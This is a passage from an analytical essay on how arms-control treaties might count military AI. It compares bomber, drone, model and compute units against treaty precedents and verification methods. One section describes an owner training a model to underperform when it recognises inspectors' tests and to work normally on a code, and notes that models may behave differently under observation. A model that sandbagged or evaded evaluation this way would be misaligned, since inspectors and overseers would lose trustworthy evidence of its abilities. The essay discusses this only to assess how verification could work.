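Russia may also have worried about American submarines. If bombers had counted at their real loads, the United States would have had to remove some 400 more warheads, most likely from submarine missiles, leaving more empty places that it could refill in a crisis. This explanation fits Russia's wider aim of a low limit on launchers or, failing that, a fairly high one on warheads. It also answers Kristensen's question, because attributing ten warheads to each bomber would have created the same pressure to take warheads off submarine missiles. But the explanation is inferred from Russia's interests, and no Russian official is on record as giving it.

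### What the discount encouraged

Kristensen's strongest objection was that the warhead allowance saved on bombers could be used for missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* put the American force at 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s. Counted at 12 warheads each, these 60 bombers would have used 720 of the 1,550 warheads allowed and left 830 for missiles. Counted at one each, they left 1,490. START I had prevented such a shift with a separate ceiling on missile warheads, which New START lacked. A rule meant to favour bombers because they are slower could therefore allow more warheads on missiles. Kristensen doubted that Russia would use this allowance, because it was retiring old missiles.

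Critics also objected that New START had dropped START I's limits of 20 and 16 cruise missiles per bomber. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) argued that Russia could build a bomber with a much larger load and still count it as one warhead, and could even put long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft, which START I had banned. That was a remote possibility, but it exposes a weakness in the rule, which discounted bombers because the weapons they then carried were slow but applied the discount whatever the aircraft carried.

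Under New START, a B-52 equipped for 20 cruise missiles and a silo holding a missile with one warhead each counted as one toward the limit of 700 missiles and bombers and one toward the limit of 1,550 warheads. This rule makes no sense as a measure of destructive power, but it is easier to defend as an incentive. It let each side keep many bomber weapons, which take hours to arrive, while using little of its warhead limit, and it counted every additional warhead on a fast missile in full. Both governments accepted the rule knowing that it was inaccurate. It rested on a judgement about which weapons make a surprise attack more likely, a question that inspecting bombers could not have settled.

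## Vehicles, drones and munitions as the unit

A treaty on military AI could count the aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and munitions that carry it. Officials used to the strategic arms treaties would find this familiar, because drones, like bombers, can be photographed and counted. The count would leave out AI that runs on ordinary computers, such as the Maven software that helps American headquarters choose targets, or AI that runs on a rented server in a cyberattack.

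How easily a machine can be counted depends heavily on its size. The American MQ-9 Reaper, an armed uncrewed aircraft, has a wingspan of about 20 metres and needs a runway. Factories build such aircraft slowly and in small numbers, and satellites can see them at their bases. Large uncrewed ships are similar, since they need harbours. The small strike drones that both sides use in Ukraine fit in a backpack and often fly only once. Some drones, called "loitering munitions", are themselves the weapon. *Armed uncrewed systems*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes them as staying in the air until they strike.

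### Precedents for counting pilotless machines

The SALT II negotiators had to separate cruise missiles from unarmed pilotless aircraft, which can look much the same. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* does this with four rules:

- If either side had tested or deployed a pilotless vehicle to deliver weapons, every vehicle of that type counted as a weapon carrier.
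- An unarmed vehicle fell outside the definition of a cruise missile only if visible design features set it apart from one.
- Neither side could convert unarmed vehicles into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, or convert such missiles into unarmed vehicles.
- Neither side planned to launch long-range unarmed vehicles from aircraft, and each promised to give notice well in advance if its plans changed. Target drones were exempt.

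These rules applied mainly to air-launched vehicles, so they would not have covered a Reaper taking off from a runway. They depended on what a vehicle carried and how far it could fly, not on whether a person or an autopilot steered it.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, counted conventional weapons on a much larger scale. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The definitions relied mostly on physical features. A tracked vehicle counted as a tank only if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres. The definition of a combat aircraft mentioned wings and weapons but not a pilot, so an armed uncrewed aircraft would have met it.

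The negotiators also listed the existing types by name. Under the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), all models and versions of a listed combat aircraft counted as that aircraft. An F-16 flown by software instead of a pilot would still have counted as one F-16. The list includes the Soviet Backfire, whose status the strategic arms negotiators never settled. It was easier to classify in these negotiations because nobody had to agree on its range.

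Armoured vehicles were harder to count because armies build many different vehicles on the same chassis, and a command post or radio vehicle can look almost exactly like a troop carrier from outside. The treaty called these vehicles "look-alikes" and left them out of the ceilings. Each government still had to declare them and provide photographs of the interior showing why they could not carry an infantry squad. The difference could be small. For example, the owner of a Soviet MT-LB could turn it from a counted troop carrier into an uncounted look-alike by removing the seats on the left side and welding the ammunition racks in place at six or more points.

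The distinction worked because inspectors could look inside the vehicles and see the welded racks, which satellites could not. Converting the vehicles back into troop carriers would also have meant cutting out the racks and refitting the seats in each one. Software has no such physical features, and a technician can load the same program onto many drones.

Even the physical definitions and counting rules were "painstakingly negotiated", according to the *Letter of Transmittal* with which the White House sent the treaty to the Senate in 1991. They did not keep Russia in the treaty. *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced in Moscow* (Felgenhauer, 2015) reports that Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in March 2015. Russia formally withdrew in 2023.

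The UN Register of Conventional Arms already names uncrewed combat aircraft, though it sets no ceilings. Governments report their imports and exports each year, and may add what they hold or buy at home. UNODA lists seven main categories:

1. Battle tanks
2. Armoured combat vehicles
3. Large-calibre artillery systems
4. Combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles
5. Attack helicopters and rotary-wing unmanned combat aerial vehicles
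6. Warships
7. Missiles and missile launchers

States can choose to report small arms as well to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume, although only 75 states reported in 2025.

In 2016, a United Nations expert group recommended that the aircraft category include uncrewed combat aircraft, and the helicopter category now has a matching entry. The wording suits large aircraft better than small ones. An uncrewed helicopter must have "an integrated fire control and aiming system", so a hobby quadcopter rigged to drop a grenade probably does not qualify. Fixed-wing drones qualify if they engage targets "by employing" missiles, bombs or other weapons, and it is debatable whether this covers a drone that is itself the bomb.

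Uncrewed boats show the same gap more clearly. The Register counts a vessel as a warship if it displaces at least 500 tonnes or can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) examines 60 military programmes for uncrewed vessels in 17 countries. Almost half of the vessels carried weapons or could carry them, but the armed ones generally met neither condition. They were still causing damage, and the study lists 43 verified attacks between 2019 and 2024, at least 22 of them in 2024.

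Governments can revise the Register's thresholds. According to UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, they lowered the artillery threshold from 100 millimetres to 75 in 2003 and the warship threshold from 750 tonnes to 500 in 2006. García García and colleagues proposed lowering the warship threshold again or creating a category for armed uncrewed vessels, among other options. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope as a 2025 report by the Secretary-General recommended. A notice from UNODA (2026) two months later still refers to seven main categories, so the decision does not seem to have added one, though it may have changed the descriptions of the existing ones.

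Such revisions are slow, and Russia has told a United Nations committee that it is sceptical about widening the Register. Other treaties can also copy an outdated list. The Arms Trade Treaty took its list of weapons largely from the Register, and *ATT Scope* (2026), a statement by the arms trade campaign group Control Arms, says that some thought the list too limited and out of date on the day governments adopted the treaty.

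### The same airframe with different software

All these precedents classify a machine by its size, weapons or range. A limit on autonomous weapons would have to classify it by how it chooses targets, which depends on software. One drone may be under a pilot's control throughout its flight while a physically identical one can pick its own targets, and a count of airframes would put both in the same category.

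Inspectors might be able to tell them apart by examining the drones. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes ways to check whether a machine contains AI and which functions that AI can control. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's code, which no government is likely to allow. Even with full access, inspectors could not easily interpret code produced by machine learning.

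Mittelsteadt's way around this is to open only part of the machine. To check that a drone cannot fire without a person's order, inspectors would work as follows:

1. The parties agree on the subsystem that carries out the restricted function, here the release of weapons, and open it to inspection as a "verification zone".
2. Everything else, such as fuel management, can stay secret in "quarantine zones". Inspectors assume that any of these may contain AI.
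3. The inspectors trace every route by which an instruction can reach the weapons.
4. If an order to fire can come from a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out that AI controls the weapons. If it can come only through open subsystems from a human operator, the drone passes.

The owner can keep the zones apart by not wiring them together, or can filter what passes between them with a short piece of software called a "checkpoint". The checkpoint could let a navigation program send target coordinates to the weapons but block an order to fire. Inspectors would then have to understand only the checkpoint and the open zones.

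This arrangement works well for an aircraft like the Reaper, which carries missiles and releases them. It works poorly for a one-way drone, which attacks by flying into its target. The navigation software that Mittelsteadt would leave in a secret zone therefore controls the attack. Designers could put the fuse in a verification zone and require a person to arm it just before impact, but jamming has often cut the radio link by then.

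Mittelsteadt describes several other methods, some for the first inspection and some for checking that nothing has changed since.

| Method | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing orders through a verification zone | Whether hidden software could give the order to fire | The owner changes the code after the inspectors leave |
| Looking for AI chips | Whether the machine has hardware designed to run AI | An ordinary processor can also run AI, though often more slowly |
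| Hashing the code | Whether the code has changed since the last inspection | The owner presents approved code for the check and flies with other code |
| Comparing scrambled ("obfuscated") code | Whether the code has changed, without revealing how it works | Experts could unscramble the best versions of the time in about a day, so owners may refuse |
| Recording the electronics' radio emissions | Whether the machine is running unfamiliar code | Ageing chips, power lines and jammers also alter the emissions |

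Looking for chips is the simplest of these methods and would be useful for large aircraft, whose software has to react very quickly. It is least useful for small drones, which Mittelsteadt concedes may need only an ordinary processor. Finding an AI chip also proves little, since the same chip could help a drone navigate or stabilise its camera.

Hashing is the most developed method. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. An inspector can therefore keep the string as a record without learning any secrets. But harmless changes also produce a new string. Armed forces update drone software often, and inspectors could not tell from a new string whether engineers had fixed a faulty battery gauge or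 added target selection.

Mittelsteadt cites experiments in which the emissions method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. Detection by a sensor on a military drone would be harder, because the drone flies through jamming and its learned software may behave differently with each new scene.

Mittelsteadt does not claim that any of this is ready to use, but argues that imperfect verification can still deter cheating. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification should reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Repeated inspections might meet that standard for a few dozen large aircraft, but with thousands of small drones, a government could load forbidden software between inspections.

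### Millions of small drones

In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying only about 50,000 a year, but wanted at least a million within the next two or three years. These round figures include unarmed drones and are not quite comparable, because they mix output, estimated capacity and purchases. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a review of 2025, finds that manufacturers are making and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before.

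At four million drones a year, or about 11,000 a day, Ukraine or Russia could make 20,000 in less than two days, which is as many drones as the CFE Treaty allowed tanks for a whole alliance. A census of small drones would be out of date before anyone finished it, because troops at the front use them up almost as quickly as factories deliver them.

Inspectors would also find it hard to decide which drones to count. Some armed drones are commercial models with explosives attached. SALT II's rule for unarmed pilotless vehicles depended on visible design features, but a camera drone has no visible feature that would prevent a soldier from taping a grenade to it.

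### A type rule for autonomy

A treaty on drones could copy SALT II's type rule, under which one test made every missile of a type count.

Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 autonomous strike drones, defined as drones that can select and attack a target without a person's approval. If any drone of a type carries out such an attack in a test, every drone of that type counts. One government has 20,000 drones of a single type, and none of them count because human pilots have always flown them. Engineers then load new software onto one drone, and in a test it finds and hits a truck without a person's approval. All 20,000 drones now count, which puts the government 19,000 over the limit.

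The type rule is easier to verify than a count based on inspecting drones one at a time, because inspectors need to know only how many drones of the type exist and whether one has passed the test, not what is on each drone. Suppose inspections were the only check, and the government declared 1,000 autonomous drones by serial number but secretly put the software on another 1,000. Inspectors who examined ten of the 19,000 undeclared drones at random would have a chance of 1 − (18/19)¹⁰, or about 42 per cent, of finding at least one with the software. The chance would be lower if the owners had time to erase the software.

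The rule would also prevent a government from suddenly exceeding the ceiling by installing software. All 20,000 drones would count as autonomous from the day one of them was tested with the program, so installing it on the other 19,999 would not change the total. A government that wanted to keep all its drones would have to give up testing autonomy on them, which might slow the technology more than the ceiling itself would.

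Governments would have good reasons to refuse. Counting every launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk used up about a fifth of one Soviet allowance. Here a single test would bring the count to twenty times the allowance. To get back within it, the government would have to destroy 19,000 working drones, because no visible change could show that a drone had lost its autonomy. The government might not control the test either. An engineer at a drone company, a unit at the front or a foreign customer could load the software and put the whole fleet over the allowance in an afternoon.

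The other side would also have to detect the test, which is harder with drones than with missiles. Foreign radars could follow a missile's test flights, but a drone that chooses its own target flies much like one flown by a skilled pilot. The absence of a radio control signal would be a clue, but some piloted drones receive their commands through a long optical fibre and emit no such signal either. Developers can also do much of the testing in simulation or inside a hangar.

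SALT II's rule erred mainly by counting too many launchers. The drone rule could err in either direction, because it would count 20,000 drones for a government that tested openly but none for one that tested in secret.

Even a government that obeyed the rule could avoid the limit by changing its designs. It could replace its single type with 20 types of 1,000 drones each, with slightly different wings. Testing the software on one type would then bring its counted total to 1,000, exactly the limit. It could later copy the software to the other 19 types without another visible test. Or it could test the software on a type of which it owned only ten. Missile builders could not do this so easily, because the stage that releases the warheads is part of the missile and has to work with it.

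The negotiators might respond by defining a type by its onboard computer instead of its airframe, so that all drones with the same computer would count together. Manufacturers would then have a reason to sell the computer as a separate kit and leave it off the drone until a crisis. The treaty would have to count kits as well, which are too small for satellites to find. The 33,000 guidance kits that the Pentagon ordered for Ukraine would probably fall outside the definition because a pilot still chooses the target, but new software that let the kits select targets would bring them within it.

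### Large platforms and small drones against the six tests

A simpler attribution rule, like START I's for missiles, would count every armed drone above a certain size as autonomous, whatever its software. Inspectors would not need to examine code, and a software change could not affect the total. The table shows how well large platforms and small drones would work as units under such a rule.

| Test | Large uncrewed aircraft and ships | Small drones |
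|---|---|---|
| The unit is discrete | Yes | Mostly, though kits and parts complicate the count |
| The other side can see it | Yes, at airfields and in ports | No |
| It keeps its identity over time | Yes, with a serial number | No, many last for one flight |
| Adding one is slow and costly | Yes | No, a large producer can make 1,000 in hours |
| It tracks military effect | Partly, because software changes what it can do | Poorly, because the effect depends on numbers and software |
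| One side's unit is comparable with the other's | Roughly, within a class of size and weapons | No, ranges and payloads vary too much |

As units to count, large platforms work about as well as heavy bombers did. Two willing governments could agree now on a ceiling of, say, 300 armed uncrewed aircraft above five tonnes each, and could probably check it with satellites and occasional inspections. The ceiling would limit the force that AI might one day control but not AI itself, since the aircraft could be remotely piloted or fully autonomous. It would also penalise an air force that kept a pilot in control of every aircraft, even if the treaty was meant to preserve human control.

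Small drones fail nearly every test. Even drones that can strike are not easily comparable, because one that drops a grenade a few kilometres away would count the same as a one-way drone that can hit a distant city. SIPRI notes that the more capable one-way drones increasingly resemble short-range missiles. Negotiators could perhaps count the largest of these as missiles, but that would not help with the millions of smaller drones.

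A ceiling on large platforms alone would encourage governments to build more small ones. Glenn Kent expected a cap on missile numbers to have the opposite effect. Lowering the size threshold would help only a little. Most of the uncrewed vessels that García García and colleagues examined displaced 10 tonnes or less, so they would fall below even a threshold of just over 10 tonnes, about a fiftieth of the Register's figure for warships.

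## Models as the unit

A treaty could count trained models instead of the machines that carry them. For example, it might allow each side 20 military models, or only five above an agreed level of ability and any number below it. This would cover AI that runs on ordinary computers, which a count of drones and ships would miss. But the parties would need to agree on what counts as one model, which is much harder than agreeing on what counts as one silo.

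### Where one model ends and another begins

Suppose a defence ministry owns a large model for analysing intelligence, called Model A. Over a year its engineers do five things:

1. They copy the file, byte for byte, to 500 headquarters.
2. They fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, so that it picks out targets in drone video.
3. They compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, a technique called quantisation, so that it runs on cheaper hardware.
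4. They train a much smaller Model B from scratch to imitate Model A's outputs, a technique called distillation.
5. They build a system in which Model A and two separately trained models divide up the work.

The number of models the ministry now has depends on the counting rule.

| What the engineers added | Models added, counting different files | Models added, counting training runs from scratch |
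|---|---|---|
| 500 exact copies | 0 | 0 |
| The fine-tuned version | 1 | 0 |
| The compressed version | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 |
| The two other models in the system | 2 | 2 |
| Total, including Model A | 6 | 4 |

Counting files is precise, because a hash shows whether two files are identical. But changing a single weight produces a different file, so every minor update would count as another model under the ceiling. Counting training runs avoids this problem, but then turning an intelligence analyst's assistant into a targeting program adds nothing to the total.

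Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models cost much less to adapt to a new task than older, narrower ones did. A model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence, and one that assists with medical diagnosis can be adapted for battlefield triage. A treaty that counted only military models would therefore let a government keep civilian ones in reserve and fine-tune them for military use later.

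### Copies

A ceiling on distinct models does not limit how many copies run at once. The ministry's 500 copies did not raise the count under either rule, and 500,000 would not have raised it either. SALT I had a similar fault because it counted launchers but not the warheads on their missiles. However, a missile can carry only a limited number of warheads, while the number of copies of a model that can run is limited only by the computers available.

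Copying is also quick. If Model A has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the file is two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about 27 minutes. A model for a small drone may have only a few million weights and take up no more space than a photograph.

Deleting a model in front of inspectors shows only that one copy is gone. To rule out another, the inspectors would have to search every drive in the country. By contrast, when a crew blew up a silo under START I, satellites could photograph the result, and replacing the silo would have taken months of visible construction.

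Some of a model's ability can survive even if its owner deletes every copy it has, because other developers may have stolen the weights or trained their own models on its outputs (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from the leaders as they do now. That estimate covers distillation and several other ways of learning, so it does not isolate the effect of copying.

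### When the law treats a changed model as new

Regulators of commercial AI have already had to decide when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility. The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission applies the European Union's AI Act. The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to draw a clear line around a model. Under its broad definition, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it acquires its general abilities, and remains the same model through any later changes by the same developer.

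A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose Model A took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A contractor could retrain it for targeting with 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the limit of 2 × 10²⁵. Yet the AI Act presumes that a model trained from scratch with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark.

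The treatment of derived models is uneven, too:

- If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the computing that trained the large model does not count toward the small one's total. The computing used to generate the training examples does count, unless those examples are public.
- If a developer merges the weights of two models, the computing behind both counts. Two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would become one of 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold, although averaging their weights takes almost no work.
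- If a developer leaves the two models separate and has them work together, there are no merged weights to count, and each keeps its own total.

These rules are reasonable for deciding who must write documentation and assess risks, since a developer gains little by disguising a new model as an old one. But it would gain a great deal by doing so under a treaty ceiling on models, and the Commission's rule would let a defence ministry modify its own models without limit.

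American state laws are less exact. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one, but sets no percentage at which a change becomes substantial. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

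None of the three laws would cover most military models. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's guidelines also concern general-purpose models that companies place on the market, so they would not cover a ministry's in-house model or a narrow program that only recognises vehicles. The two state laws regulate developers, and neither California nor New York can tell the Pentagon which models to run. SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

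The same problem arose with modified missiles in the strategic arms treaties, which used much finer measurements. Under SALT II, a land-based missile was a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from that of an existing one, or if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant. START I allowed differences of up to 10 per cent in some of these, including launch-weight. Even so, in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a prohibited second new type, the SS-25, and the Soviet Union replied that the missile was a modernised SS-13.

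The two governments were arguing about the size and weight of an object, but the Commission's one-third rule measures the effort that went into a change, which nobody can determine from the finished file. An inspector would have to rely on the developer's records, and the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30 per cent. Effort is also a poor guide to the result, since a brief fine-tuning run can give a model a new military use and a long one may achieve very little.

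### Classing models by what they can do

START I attributed warheads to a new missile type largely based on its flight tests. A treaty could classify AI models in a similar way. The parties would agree on a set of tests, such as finding camouflaged vehicles in poor video or breaking into a protected network. If any version of a model passed, every copy and every version from the same training run would count as a model of that class, so nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned version was a new model.

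*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes the most developed proposal for such tests, though it is meant for American export controls and regulation, not a treaty. Gupta and Reddie object that the US government judges a model's danger by the computing behind it because computing is easy to count. They note that Ukraine's forces use models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading chip. A test of ability would cover these models if they did well on a military task.

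Gupta and Reddie would define each test by its data, scoring, conditions and hardware. A test of target recognition could measure how many real targets a model finds, and how many of its detections are false, as the images get worse or jamming increases. They distinguish such tests from tests of knowledge. A model may answer detailed questions about a chemical weapon's ingredients without being able to design a workable way to make one.

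A federal standards body would design the tests, and companies would submit their models to a secure government computing centre with no connection to outside networks. The tests would be "live", meaning that evaluators would keep running them on new combinations of data, algorithms and chips. If a dangerous task became possible on mid-range chips, the government would tighten its export thresholds.

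Parts of this are already normal practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how some developers decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. Developers can test for these abilities by having novices simulate the steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

A ceiling would be simpler to write if one number could stand for ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. He wanted developers to agree on levels of loss that they would not go below until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and discusses his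 proposal.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. The figures below come from a Chinese report on the paper, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"). The ability score is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI created.

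| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The similar losses hint, but do not prove, that GPT-4o and o3 may share a pre-training run. If they do, they would be one model under the Commission's definition.

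Comparing developers is harder still. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a level of 0.9 at one company cannot be compared with 0.9 at another. Two governments could agree on a common text for measuring loss, but developers could then train their models on it.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including ability scores after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This is a sensible way to supervise a company, but it does not produce numbers that two governments could add up and compare with a ceiling.

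### Why a low score proves little

In the missile treaties, the highest number of warheads tested on a missile type was a fairly good upper limit on how many it would carry. A model's test score is instead a lower limit on what the model can do, because its owner may later get it to do more.

Test results depend on how the tester uses the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for models in a basic set-up and for the same kind of model with better prompts, tools and supporting software. These improvements don't require changing the model's weights. An inspector who runs a simple test could therefore record a low score for a model that its owner's engineers make much more useful within days.

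The owner could also get a low score deliberately, by training the model to fail when it recognises the inspectors' questions and to work normally when an operator enters a code. A model may even behave differently under observation without anyone intending it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this behaviour to malware that stays inactive in a test environment and runs on a real target.

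*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that AI companies justify releasing their models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound, and that tests difficult enough to show this are becoming hard to find. A treaty that classified models by test score would put two models with full marks in the same class, even if one were far more capable.

START I's 40 per cent rule set a minimum warhead count for a missile based on its throw-weight, to guard against tests with too few warheads. Negotiators could similarly attribute a minimum capability to a model based on its training compute. But throw-weight physically limits how many warheads a missile can lift, whereas better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute.

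### Handing over a military model

Even a perfect test requires access to the model. New START's inspectors could count covered objects on a missile without learning how a warhead worked, and they could not take a warhead away with them. But a tester who obtains a copy of a targeting model has the weapon's software. The tester's government could use it or search it for weaknesses, such as a paint pattern that causes the model to classify a tank as a lorry.

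Keeping the file in a sealed computing centre would solve only part of this. Gupta and Reddie designed their centre for American companies dealing with their own government, and neither China nor Russia would send a military model to an American centre. A jointly run centre might be acceptable, but even the scores would be sensitive. If they show that a model's accuracy collapses at a certain level of jamming, the other side learns how much jamming it needs. The owner would also have to prove that the model in the centre is the one its forces use. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which checking a limit requires more openness than a government can safely allow.

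*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contrasts verification for AI with verification under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors under that treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The missiles looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable physical signal shows what a model will do, and researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet supply evidence that experts would generally accept.

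Fujimoto and Benz care about a model's behaviour at least as much as its ability. They cite simulations in which researchers put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly. A treaty that sorted models by ability could put a cautious model and a reckless one in the same class.

They also draw a discouraging comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system despite decades of talks. Private industry is heavily involved in biology, the ability to do research has spread around the world, and most of the technology has civilian uses. The same is true of AI, which also changes faster and exists as software. They concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, but see a role for confidence-building measures in the meantime.

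They mainly propose a research programme. Governments would agree on which parts of a military system to open to inspection, such as weights, code, training data or logs, and on inspection methods that protect the rest. Several parties would check the systems, instead of each government vouching for its own. Researchers would also look for safeguards that resist tampering and for ways to monitor the computing that goes into military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computing may track risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this. The small models on Ukrainian drones are evidence against this idea, although it may hold better for large planning and command systems.

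### Models against the six tests

| Test | How models do |
|---|---|
| The unit is discrete | Partly. A file is discrete, but fine-tuning and distillation blur where one model ends |
| The other side can see it | No |
| It keeps its identity over time | No, because developers keep changing models |
| Adding one is slow and costly | Yes for training a large model from scratch, no for copying or adapting one |
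| It tracks military effect | Partly, if tests measure ability, but the effect also depends on tools, weapons and the number of copies |
| One side's unit is comparable with the other's | Only on shared tests that both sides trust |

The best reason to count models is that they are expensive to produce, but this is true only of large models trained from scratch. A treaty might therefore limit how many large models each side trains in a year, instead of how many it owns. Copies would not affect the count, and neither government would have to prove that it had deleted any models. However, each would have to detect the other's training runs, and the limit would not cover the small models that guide drones.

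## Training compute and chips as the unit

A large training run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, so a government that wants to detect another country's runs can look for the chips. A treaty could build on this by limiting either the training compute of each run or the chips themselves.

A developer uses up training compute during a run, as a bomber burns fuel on a flight. Chips, like bombers, are a stock that an official can list today and expect to find again next month. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per run would let a country with enough chips carry out fifty such runs a year. A limit on chips would restrict everything the country did with them, including inference, but its developers could still complete a very large run by taking longer.

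### Estimating the compute in a run

Developers of language models usually estimate training compute with the formula

C = 6ND,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes in training. For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, which makes six. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

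6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can roughly check the developer's own figure for training compute. Many proposals use the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, as a yardstick. It can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 per cent of that speed, the run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 184 days, or 10,000 for about 18.

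Even so, the parties would need counting rules. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If a model has 700 billion parameters but uses only 70 billion for each token, the chips still do 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but a rule that counted every parameter would give ten times as many. The parties would also have to decide whether later training on the same model adds to its total, and whether an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, since the 16-bit operation takes about twice as long.

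### Why compute is the favoured candidate

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why so many proposals start with compute. Developers of the most capable models need it, and the amount they use has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A government can also withhold a chip from someone, whereas anyone with a copy of a file can make another. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

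Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 in early 2025, and it needed many of them to serve its users. A government could copy a finished model in half an hour, but if it lacked the chips to train one, it would have to buy them or spend years building factories to make them.

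### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Current laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but they do not limit how much compute anyone may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because they believe it could cause human extinction.

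| Rule | Training compute | What applies above that level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the government |
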